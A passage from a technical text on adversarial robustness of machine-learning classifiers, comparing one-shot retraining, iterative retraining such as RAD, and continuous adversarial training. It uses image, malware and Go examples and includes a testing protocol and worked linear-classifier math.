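*Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between "known" examples, which exist before the defence, and "new" ones, which an attacker generates against the defended model. The researchers used FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative method to attack a network that classified breast tissue images as cancerous or not. They then retrained only its final, fully connected layers.

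Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.3%, and the retrained network handled 90% of the known examples. For new examples, the results table has no percentage, only the remark that the defence "does not detect them". The paper also doesn't state whether the 90% was measured on held-out examples or on the retraining set, so it may partly reflect memorisation.

The study's comparison with another defence is more useful. That defence passes the data through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it with less noise. Two versions of it handled 60.4% and 70.5% of the known examples, well below the 90% for retraining. Yet attackers had more trouble finding new examples against them, and some of the new examples had changes that a person could see. Retraining therefore ranks first on known examples but last on new ones. A tester should also record the size of the changes,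 because some of the successful attacks no longer met the requirement that a person shouldn't notice them.

### Attacks that miss most adversarial examples

A fresh attack that is too weak can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) compares three attacks on the same MNIST network, allowing each pixel to change by up to 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. FGSM found one adversarial example among the 10,000 test images. Szegedy and colleagues' slower optimisation method found about 130. The paper's own method, which solves a linear program in the region around each image where the network is exactly linear, found about 715.

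Bastani and colleagues then retrained the network once on examples from the method of Szegedy and colleagues. The number of vulnerable images fell by 23%, from 132 to 102, when measured with that same method, but by less than 4%, from 715 to 689, when measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the attack. The two drops are almost the same in absolute terms, at 30 and 26 images, so the network improved a little by either measure. The serious error would be to conclude from the first method that only 1% of images remained vulnerable, when the true figure was at least 6.9%.

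Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found a much larger gap on ImageNet. They trained a network on one-step examples that pushed each image towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The training was continuous, so the examples never went out of date. They tested the network with the same one-step attack and with an iterative version that takes many small steps towards the same class. The table gives accuracy for different budgets on the 0-to-255 scale.

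| Attack in the test | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At ε = 16, the trained network's accuracy is 73.9% under the one-step attack but 1.5% under a 20-step iterative attack.

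In the one-step rows, the trained network's accuracy rises from 73.5% to 74.5% as the budget grows from 2 to 8. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because a budget of 8 allows everything that a budget of 2 allows. The one-step attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples within the larger budget.

The attack's objective also affects the measured accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues also tried an iterative attack that raised the loss on the true label, which left the trained network with 23.2% accuracy at ε = 16. With the same budget and number of steps, the attack aimed at the least likely class left it with 1.5%.

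FGSM also has a problem the paper calls label leaking. It uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. The network's accuracy on FGSM examples then exceeds its accuracy on clean images. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are less predictable. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advise against evaluating a model with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label.

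### Gradients that mislead the attack

Iterative attacks can fail too if the model's gradients don't point towards its mistakes. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients when the defence's design causes it. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the gradient doesn't find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences it examined from one machine learning conference relied on this effect.

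The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways a defence can make a model's gradient unreliable. The defence may contain a step with no usable gradient, it may add randomness so that the gradient changes from one run to the next, or it may pass the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. One-shot retraining adds none of these. The risk of an unreliable gradient is greater when the defender combines retraining with input cleaning or random noise, or when the model is a forest, which has no useful gradient to begin with.

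Training on one-step examples can also mask gradients. The loss on those examples falls if the model learns to classify every image within the perturbation budget correctly, but also if the gradient at the original image merely starts to point in a harmless direction.

A tester can look for several signs of masking:

- Examples transferred from another model do more damage than a white-box attack. *Fluently Lying* (2026) treats this as the main sign.
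- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- Random changes within the budget fool the model where the gradient attack failed.
- Accuracy stays well above zero even when the budget is large enough to turn any image grey.

None of these signs should appear if the attack works, but their absence doesn't prove that it does. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the usual five signs don't cover every case and so aren't a conclusive test. It is better to add an attack that needs no gradients, such as a search that uses only the model's outputs. For decision trees, exact algorithms can find the smallest input change that alters the prediction without using gradients.

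### Too few queries and faulty software

An attack may stop too early and make a model look more robust than it is. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number of attack steps from 10 to 500, and two of the adversarially trained models it compared lost accuracy sharply. The tester should keep adding steps until accuracy stops falling.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built combinations of attacks on image classifiers for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. They compared these combinations with AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks with fixed settings. For changes measured by the sum of absolute pixel differences, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 models with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.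 For Euclidean distance, 4,000 queries were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The result of a test therefore depends on how the tester divides the queries among attacks, as well as on the number of queries.

Software can weaken an attack without any visible error. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, an automated version of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the loss function and the number of restarts. Running the attack on the old model first is an easy check, since an attack that fails there can't show whether retraining helped.

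For malware, the number of queries is a bigger constraint, since AIMED would need nearly 13 hours per model to attack 1,000 files. Stopping the search early on the retrained model because successes are rarer would make that model look stronger than it is.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

Carlini and colleagues consider testing with standard attacks at default settings to be of very limited use, because the attacks' designers tuned those settings against older defences. They ask testers to work out why an existing attack might fail on the particular defence and to change the attack accordingly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applies this approach to thirteen published defences. For each one, the researchers looked for a possible weakness, wrote a loss function to guide gradient descent towards it, chose a way to minimise that loss, and repeated the process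 with what they had learned. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) repeats the advice for defences of language models, where human attackers often do better than automated ones.

One-shot retraining adds no separate component for an attacker to bypass, so the tester adapts the attack mostly by using what is known about the retraining set. For example, an attacker who knows that the defender retrained on AIMED's output would try edits that AIMED rarely makes. If the tester attacks through a surrogate, the surrogate has to learn from the retrained model's outputs, because a surrogate that copies the old model only produces examples that, like stored ones, aren't adapted to the new model.

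Scionis and colleagues more recently found that testing with one budget isn't enough. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by robust accuracy and then varied the budget. With Euclidean distance, 17 of the defences moved at least five places in the ranking. The curve ρ(ε) avoids an arbitrary choice of budget, but it covers only one distance measure, and hardening a model under one measure may not protect it under another.

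### A protocol for the tester

1. Write down the threat model, the budget and the acceptable false-alarm rate before running any attack. Set aside test inputs and use the same ones for both models. With 1,000 inputs, sampling error alone can shift an accuracy near 50% by about three points either way.
2. Attack the old model. If the attack rarely succeeds even with a generous budget, fix it or try another implementation.
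3. Store the altered inputs and the size of each change. Discard any that are invalid or no longer deserve their original label.
4. Measure the clean accuracy and false-alarm rate of both models, then the new model's accuracy on the stored examples.
5. Attack the new model from the same starting inputs, with at least as many steps or queries as before. Increase the number until accuracy stops falling.
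6. Repeat with an attack that played no part in retraining, and with one that needs no gradients. Try examples transferred from a separately trained model as well.
7. Combine the results by taking the smallest successful change for each input across all attacks, including the stored examples. Plot robust accuracy against the budget for both models.
8. Report each attack's settings, software and number of queries, and state which model each set of examples came from.

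## Why one round falls short and what further rounds add

A retrained model can do well on stored examples and badly under a fresh attack because the stored examples exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the attacker can now search for weaknesses in the new one. For a linear classifier, the defender can calculate this difference in performance from the old and new weights. More rounds of attack and retraining can remove the difference but don't always, and the outcome depends largely on whether the defender keeps the examples from earlier rounds.

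### What a low training loss guarantees

Suppose the defender makes one adversarial example $x'_i$ from each of the $n$ training inputs $x_i$, always staying within the budget. The one-shot objective then counts two losses for each input, one at $x_i$ and one at $x'_i$. An attacker may choose either of these points, or any other point within the budget, so the average of the two losses can't exceed the largest loss the attacker can cause. Averaging over all inputs gives

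$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+L(\theta,x'_i,y_i)\Big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)$$

The left side is half the one-shot training loss per input, and the right side is the worst-case loss that continuous adversarial training tries to minimise. Because the left side is only a lower bound, a high training loss proves that the model is vulnerable, but the worst-case loss can still be high when the training loss is low. A defender who wants a guarantee therefore needs an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

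### When a linear model leaves a gap

A linear model's margin is y(w·x + b), where the label y is +1 or −1, so it is positive when the model is right. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the strongest attack adds −yε·sign(w) to x, a result that Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) use in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. This change doesn't depend on x, so the attack moves every input of a class by the same amount.

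Let $w_0$ be the weights before retraining, and $w_1$ and $b_1$ the weights and bias afterwards. The defender made the stored examples using the signs of $w_0$, so the new model's margin on a stored example is

$$y(w_1\cdot x+b_1)-\varepsilon\sum_j w_{1,j}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{0,j})$$

A fresh attack uses the signs of $w_1$ instead, which leaves a margin of

$$y(w_1\cdot x+b_1)-\varepsilon\sum_j |w_{1,j}|$$

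Subtracting the second from the first, a feature whose weight kept its sign contributes nothing. A feature whose weight changed sign contributes twice its absolute weight, because the stored example moves it by ε in a direction that now helps the model. The gap is therefore

$$2\varepsilon\sum_{j:\ \text{sign changed}}|w_{1,j}|$$

A weight that was exactly zero before retraining adds only $\varepsilon|w_{1,j}|$, since the old attack left that feature alone.

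If no weight changes sign or goes from zero to nonzero, the stored examples are still the strongest attack on the new model. One round then leaves no gap, and testing on those examples gives the same result as a fresh attack, though the model may still misclassify many of them. The defender can check whether any weights changed this way without running an attack. Dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute weights gives a distance per feature, which equals 2ε times the share of that sum on features whose weights changed sign.

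If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the change, the strongest attack moves the input directly against the weights. The gap is then ε‖w₁‖₂(1 − cos φ), where φ is the angle between the old and new weights. Any rotation of the weights leaves a gap, though a small rotation leaves a very small one. For a deep network, the per-feature formula holds only roughly, with the gradient of the margin at each input in place of the weights, so the signs may change for some images and not for others.

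### An example with two features

This example has two training points, (1, 0.5) labelled +1 and (−1, −0.5) labelled −1, and an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.9. The defender uses a hard-margin linear classifier, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. The two points are mirror images through the origin, so the boundary always passes through the origin and we only need to track the positive point.

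The first weights are proportional to (1, 0.5). Both are positive, so the attack lowers both features by 0.9 and produces (0.1, −0.4). The score there is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the classifier gets this point wrong.

One-shot retraining adds (0.1, −0.4) and its mirror image to the training set, and the new weights are proportional to (1, −1). The new classifier scores both the original and the stored example at 0.5, so it makes no mistakes on its training set. But the second weight has changed sign, so a fresh attack raises the second feature instead of lowering it and reaches (0.1, 1.4), where the score is −1.3. The drop from 0.5 to −1.3 matches the gap the formula predicts, 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8.

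Retraining has made the classifier easier to fool. An attacker had to change each feature by 0.83 to reach the first boundary, but only by 0.25 to reach the second.

What happens next depends on which examples the defender keeps. If the training set contains both (0.1, −0.4) and (0.1, 1.4), the two examples have the same first feature, but their second features have opposite signs. The hard-margin classifier then has weights proportional to (1, 0), so the second feature has no effect on its output. The attacker can lower the first feature from 1 to no lower than 0.1, which is still positive, so no allowed attack succeeds.

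If the defender keeps the original points but only the latest adversarial examples, the weights become proportional to (1, 1). The strongest attack on them is (0.1, −0.4), the example the defender has just discarded. Retraining on it returns the weights to (1, −1), and they alternate between the two forever.

| Positive training points | Weights | Strongest attack | Score under attack | Change needed to reach the boundary |
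|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0.1, −0.4) | −0.1 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0.5), (0.1, −0.4) | (1, −1) | (0.1, 1.4) | −1.3 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.5), (0.1, −0.4), (0.1, 1.4) | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.5), (0.1, 1.4) | (1, 1) | (0.1, −0.4) | −0.3 | 0.75 |

The last column allows a fair comparison because it doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. No linear classifier could do better than 1.00 here, since an attacker who can change each feature by 1 can move both points to the origin.

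### Retraining until the attack finds nothing new

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) turned the keep-everything version into a general method, RAD, in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*. They designed it for problems such as spam, where only the malicious inputs have an author who wants to evade the classifier. RAD works with any learning algorithm and any attack:

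1. Train on the original data and all the adversarial examples stored so far.
2. Attack every malicious training input using the current model.
3. Store each result that is not already in the collection for that input. Never remove one.
4. If the attack produced nothing new, stop. Otherwise return to step 1.

The stopping rule is what provides the upper bound. Let A(θ, x) be the attack's output for input x and model θ. If the attack can't get x past the model, it returns x unchanged. The adversarial risk of the model is its total loss when every malicious input has gone through the attack. Let $N_i$ be the stored examples made from input $x_i$. When RAD stops, the attack on the final model has produced only points that are already in the training set, so $A(\theta,x_i)$ is one of the points in $\{x_i\}\cup N_i$. Losses are never negative, so counting the other points as well can only raise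 the total:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}}L\big(\theta,A(\theta,x_i),y_i\big)\;\le\;\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}}\ \sum_{x\in\{x_i\}\cup N_i}L(\theta,x,y_i)$$

If we add the loss on harmless inputs and any penalty on large weights to both sides, the left side becomes the adversarial risk and the right side becomes the final training loss. A low training loss at this point does guarantee a low adversarial risk. Li and colleagues state their proposition for the lowest adversarial risk that any model could achieve, but their proof also bounds the risk of the model RAD returns, which is what a defender wants to know.

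In the two-feature example, with both classes under attack, the loop stops at (1, 0). The attack's last output, (0.1, 0.5), doesn't fool the model, so the attacker gains nothing from it. The model makes no errors on the training set, so the bound on its errors under attack is zero.

The bound can be loose when the training loss isn't zero. If the defender has stored k examples for an input, the training loss may count nearly the same mistake k + 1 times. So a moderate training loss after many rounds isn't necessarily a bad sign.

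### What the guarantee requires

The loop must eventually stop if the attack can produce only finitely many different examples, as with binary features. The strongest per-feature attack on a linear model also has finitely many outputs, because it raises, lowers or leaves each feature. Two features allow nine possible changes per input, but 2,000 features allow 3²⁰⁰⁰, which is too many to limit the number of rounds in practice. Li and colleagues nevertheless found that when RAD reached its stopping condition, it did so after 5 to 20 rounds. The defender could also stop after a fixed number of rounds, or when the weights hardly change, but then the proof no longer applies.

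The attack must also be as good as the real attacker's. RAD's bound concerns the attack inside the loop, and a cleverer attacker may find an evasion that it missed. Li and colleagues extend the result to an attack that sometimes fails to find the best evasion. If it fails with probability q on each of B malicious inputs, the number of errors under the best attack exceeds the bound by no more than

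$$Bq+\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\ln^2 p-8Bq\ln p}-\ln p\Big)$$

with probability at least 1 − p. For 1,000 malicious inputs, a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this allows about 19 further errors. In their experiments q fell quickly as they restarted the attack from more random points.

That allowance may be too optimistic, because the loop stops when the attack finds nothing new, not at a random moment. This can happen because the model has become robust or because the attack has failed. The longer the loop runs, the more chances it has to stop because of a failed attack. A simple precaution is to run the attack again with more restarts after the loop has stopped.

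The defender also cannot remove old examples without losing the guarantee. Giving the added examples less weight to restore the balance between malicious and harmless inputs still leaves a weaker guarantee, despite Li and colleagues' warning that it disappears. If every example keeps at least a fraction w of its full weight, the same argument gives a bound of at most 1/w times the weighted training loss. The weight of 0.76 calculated earlier for the original malware would raise the bound by about a third. Removing an example sets w to zero, which leaves no bound.

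Even when all of this holds, the guarantee covers only the training inputs, so the defender still needs to test on held-out ones.

### RAD on spam and handwritten digits

Li and colleagues tested RAD on spam filtering with the Enron emails and on MNIST digits. Their simulated attacker tries to lower the model's malicious score, but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from the original input. A parameter λ scales the penalty, so a low λ represents an attacker willing to change the input a lot. The attacker picks features at random and changes each one to best balance a lower score against the penalty. If the model still classifies the result as malicious, the attacker sends the original input.

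They first compared RAD with an earlier method that minimises adversarial risk directly by solving a large mixed-integer program. On Enron data with 30 binary features, RAD nearly matched the earlier method's F1 scores and ran much faster. The earlier method can't handle more than about 30 features, whereas RAD handled 2,000 word frequencies for Enron and 784 pixels for MNIST.

In these larger tests, ordinary logistic regression, linear support vector machines and neural networks with three hidden layers all did worse as λ fell. After RAD, their accuracy, precision and recall under attack stayed high and hardly depended on λ. In tests with binary Enron features, RAD also improved naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Neural networks resisted attack better than the linear models on continuous features before retraining, but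 worse than the other models on binary ones. RAD never significantly reduced performance on clean data and sometimes improved it.

Most of these tests used the same kind of attack inside the loop and in the final evaluation, so they show that RAD works when the defender has modelled the attacker well. The tests in which the defender's model didn't match the attacker are more informative. RAD still helped when the defender assumed the wrong cost function. It also helped when the loop used a model of human attackers and the evaluation used edits by people who had tried to get 10 spam and phishing emails past a filter. That test was more realistic but also easier, because the human edits were much less effective than the automated attack.

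Li and colleagues also point to an earlier iterative method by Kantchelian and colleagues for ensembles of decision trees, known as adversarial boosting.

### When the model goes in circles

RAD's proof doesn't apply to a defender who trains only on the latest adversarial examples, and Balcan and colleagues prove that such training can fail to converge. They study a linear classifier whose features are independent within each class. On average, feature j equals μ_j in one class and −μ_j in the other. They call a feature non-robust if |μ_j| is at most ε, because the attacker can then move the average of one class to zero or past it. In the two-feature example, the first feature is robust and the second is non-robust, since 0.5 is less than 0.9.

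In Balcan and colleagues' model, the defender trains to the optimum in each round on only the attacked inputs. Suppose a non-robust feature has a positive weight. The attack shifts the feature by ε, the attack budget, in each class, which reverses the feature's average relationship with the label. The next model then gives it a zero or negative weight, the next attack reverses the relationship again, and so on. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features, each with an average below half the budget, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

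A robust solution still exists. The game between the attacker and the defender has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The classifier is the same in every equilibrium and gives non-robust features no weight. In one such equilibrium, the attacker shifts non-robust features only until their averages in both classes are zero, instead of using the full budget, so the features carry no average signal to learn from. Keeping old examples can have the same effect. In the two-feature example, the hard-margin solution weights (0.1, −0.4) and (0.1, 1.4) in the ratio 7 to 2, which makes the second feature average exactly zero.

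In one experiment, Balcan and colleagues created data with one robust feature that agreed with the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak, non-robust features. Training only on the latest attack reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They also trained on a loss that includes the formula for the strongest attack, so that each weight update accounts for the attacker's response. This reached 70% on both measures, about what the robust feature alone allows.

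On MNIST images of 0 and 1, with a budget of 64/255 and five defender gradient steps after each attack, the two methods had robust accuracies of about 20% and 80% respectively after ten rounds. With only one step per attack, they did about equally well, but the first method's robust accuracy fell by around 10 percentage points with two steps and by almost 20 with three. Taking more steps fits the model more closely to examples that its own updates have made outdated. This favours the short updates of continuous adversarial training over a series of complete retrainings on the latest examples.

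A related theory deals with models whose deployment changes the data they later receive, as when loan applicants alter their applications to suit a credit-scoring model. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) study repeated retraining of this kind in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. Let s measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, M the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and γ the least curvature of the loss. Retraining on the latest data alone converges if

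$$\frac{\sqrt{s}\,M}{\gamma}<1$$

and they prove that above this limit there are problems on which it fails. Averaging the last two data sets raises the limit to 2/√3, or about 1.155, under slightly stronger assumptions. In a simulation based on real credit data, using two data sets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each retraining, while longer histories helped less and less.

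Their theorem doesn't cover the attack in the two-feature example, because it assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If a weight moves from slightly above zero to slightly below it, the strongest attack on that feature jumps by 2ε, so no finite s satisfies the assumption. Keeping old data still dampens the model's reaction to the latest attack, which is the reason for keeping it.

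### Repeated rounds against universal perturbations

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single pattern that changed no pixel by more than 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. It fooled VGG-F, a deep ImageNet classifier, on 93.7% of validation images.

They then made a pool of 10 patterns and trained the network for five more epochs, half of the time altering each training image with a pattern from the pool. A new pattern, computed for the retrained network, still fooled it on 76.2% of images. They repeated the procedure with 10 new patterns, and the rate rose to 80.0%. Further repetitions didn't bring it below 76.2%.

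The pool of 10 patterns was probably too small. "Universal adversarial perturbations" reports five universal patterns for GoogLeNet that were almost at right angles to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1. If VGG-F has a similar variety, training on 10 patterns leaves many others available. The paper's description also suggests that each new pool replaced the old one. If so, the network may have become vulnerable again to patterns it had already learned to resist. The paper doesn't report a test of the final network on the earlier pools, which would have shown whether this happened.

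Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018) had more success in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* by keeping every pattern. They adapted fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves, not just the latest. The network trains for several thousand steps on the original images and on copies altered with all previous patterns, and then the attacker computes a new pattern. The patterns need little storage, because each is no larger than a single image.

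The tests measured accuracy under the newest pattern, which the network had not yet trained on. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this accuracy almost matched accuracy on unaltered images with a per-pixel limit of 8. The method also improved robustness on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 16 and on ImageNet with a limit of 24, but it somewhat lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

The contrast with the VGG-F result supports keeping old examples, but the experiments also used different networks and perturbation limits. The number of rounds is another difference, since Pérolat and colleagues' learning-rate schedule for CIFAR-10 runs to 450,000 steps, or at least 45 rounds at 10,000 steps each. Neither study changed only the rule for keeping examples, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from that rule. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) also succeeded without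 storing old examples, by taking a small step to update the pattern each time it updated the network.

### Recent results on malware

In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared one-shot retraining with a loop that, like RAD, keeps all earlier examples. They trained a random forest for each of three families of Windows malware and attacked it with MAB-malware, a tool that learns which edits to a program help it evade detection. They ran each attack on the latest forest and used separate malware for the final test.

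| Malware family | Evasion before retraining | After one round | After the loop | Examples added in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |

For Mokes, one round of retraining achieved most of the improvement. For DCRat, the first two rounds achieved almost nothing, and after the second the attack again produced a full batch of 155 new examples from the training files. It found none after the third retraining, so a defender who judged the method after two rounds would have given up too early. The counts for Strab are just as hard to extrapolate, since they fell to 25 and then rose again to 99.

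The final evasion rates are based on very few files. Jurečková and colleagues used 250 malicious samples per family for training, validation and testing combined, and their percentages are consistent with test sets of 48, 53 and 50 malicious files. If so, the drop for Mokes from 6.25% to zero is a difference of three files. Zero evasions among 50 files is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The paper reports that the attacker's average number of queries for Strab rose from 31 to 3,118, but if only one of 53 files evaded detection, the second figure describes a single file. However, the differences for Strab and DCRat between one round and the full loop are much too large to be due to chance.

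As with AIMED, the forests may have learned only to recognise MAB-malware's edits, since it was the only attack in the study and the harmless files contained none of its edits. That could also explain why the number of successful attacks suddenly collapsed. The paper calls the outcome a practical equilibrium, but it can only be one against MAB-malware and its set of edits.

Retraining a detector many times is not enough if the attacker does not adapt between rounds. In *Mal-D2GAN* (2025), malware detectors retrained five times caught every adversarial example made before the retraining. After the attacker retrained the example generator against the new detector, a random forest caught only 0.29% of the new examples. Two older generators were less effective at evading detection in the same test, with the forest catching 16.96% of the new examples from one and all of those from the other.

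### Loops that run out of attacks and loops that don't

Defenders can judge how close the loop is to stopping by counting the successful attacks in each round, but this count covers only the training set. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of language models, the pool of successful attacks on one model shrank from 5,784 to 11, and training of another model ended when 227,944 attempts all failed. The study measures robustness separately, on requests not used in training.

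Progress can also be uneven. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026), 100 rounds of attack and fine-tuning gradually raised a text classifier's accuracy under attack, but tests over 20 rounds showed large swings from one round to the next. A defender who stops after a fixed number of rounds may therefore end up with a poor model. It would be safer to save the model from every round and choose the one that performs best under a fresh attack on validation data.

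*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes repeated adversarial training of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. KataGo plays far better than any human but loses to opponents trained to exploit how it misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. The researchers alternately trained KataGo against the latest opponent and trained the opponent against the new KataGo. They did this for nine rounds without coming close to a natural stopping point.

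The final version of KataGo beat all eight earlier opponents from the loop. But the ninth, trained against that version, won 42% of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues then trained another opponent from an early starting point, without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo and with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Both opponents used new variants of the ring.

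The loop never met RAD's stopping condition, because the attacker could still find new ways to win. KataGo's training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, so forgetting doesn't explain this failure. The new positions look much like the old ones to a human player, who can learn the general rule from a few examples, but KataGo didn't learn it in nine rounds of training.

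## How continuous adversarial training works and what it costs

In continuous adversarial training, the defender makes new adversarial examples for every weight update, so the examples don't go out of date. The amount of computation this takes depends mainly on the attack. With a seven-step gradient attack on a neural network, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual, though faster versions have reduced that to between one and two times. With an attack that edits and runs real programs, the same procedure could take most of a year.

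### One batch, step by step

A network trains on small groups of inputs, called batches. For each batch, the defender does the following:

1. Draw some training inputs with their labels, and apply any random crops or flips.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack every input. With PGD, this means starting from a random point inside the budget and taking K gradient steps.
3. Compute the loss on the altered inputs, using the original labels.
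4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, treating the altered inputs as constants, and update the weights.
5. Discard the altered inputs and draw the next batch.

Mądry and colleagues took 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 on MNIST. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget. They attacked each image from only one random starting point in each epoch, because the image gets a new one in the next epoch.

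In step 3, the defender can choose which inputs to train on. Mądry and colleagues used only altered inputs, following the min-max objective. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and altered inputs equal weight. The defender can also alter only half of each batch, which halves the computation needed for the attack.

### Why the gradient at the worst perturbation is the right one

The update in step 4 leaves something out. A change in the weights alters the loss at the current perturbation, but it also moves the worst perturbation somewhere else, and the update treats the perturbation as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, explains when this does no harm. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss at weights θ and perturbation δ, and let φ be the worst-case loss:

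$$\varphi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$$

If g varies smoothly with θ and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$$

We can ignore the movement of δ* when computing the gradient because the loss is at its maximum there, so a slight shift in δ* makes almost no difference. For example, if θ and δ are single numbers and g = θδ − δ²/2, the worst δ equals θ, so φ = θ²/2 and its slope is θ. Differentiating g with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which also equals θ at the maximum.

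Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their loss has kinks, because common components such as ReLU units switch abruptly between two slopes. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless, since training almost never lands exactly on a kink.

A more serious problem is that PGD may find only a local maximum. The update then lowers the loss at the perturbation PGD found, but the loss at a worse perturbation elsewhere in the budget may stay the same or rise. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still holds for an attacker confined to the region where PGD's perturbation gives the highest loss, so the update makes progress against that weaker attacker. They also observed that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly states that the theorem doesn't strictly apply,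 but that the resulting networks do resist attacks, at least of the kind used in training.

The third problem is ties, where several perturbations are equally bad. In their original argument, Mądry and colleagues wrongly claimed that a step based on any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample in which the step raises that loss, whatever the learning rate.

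The two-feature classifier from the previous section shows how this can happen. At weights (1, 0) the second feature has no effect, so every allowed change to it is equally bad. Suppose the attack happens to lower both features of the point (1, 0.5) by 0.9, which gives (0.1, −0.4). For a point labelled +1, gradient descent adds a multiple η of the attacked point to the weights, so they become (1 + 0.1η, −0.4η). The strongest attack now raises the second feature instead and reaches (0.1, 1.4), where the score is

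$$0.1(1+0.1\eta)-0.56\eta = 0.1-0.55\eta$$

The worst-case score was 0.1 before the update, so every step size makes it worse.

Latorre and colleagues' correction combines the gradients from several attacks. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as a search for the best weighted mixture of these gradients. In the example, mixing (0.1, −0.4) and (0.1, 1.4) in the ratio 7 to 2 gives (0.1, 0), and a step in that direction does raise the worst-case score.

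Exact ties are probably rare in practice. If the second weight is slightly above zero, the strongest attack is unique, and the update correctly pushes the weight down, though a large step may overshoot. But near-ties may be common. Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima around each image that had similar losses and lay almost at right angles to one another. Latorre and colleagues report that their method made training more stable and improved robustness faster early on, for networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a step that rescales the values inside the network). For networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and they write that current theory can't explain why.

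### Counting the passes

A pass is one forward and one backward computation for every training input. An ordinary epoch takes one pass, and each attack step adds another, because computing the gradient with respect to the input takes about as much computation as computing the gradient with respect to the weights. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore estimate that training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

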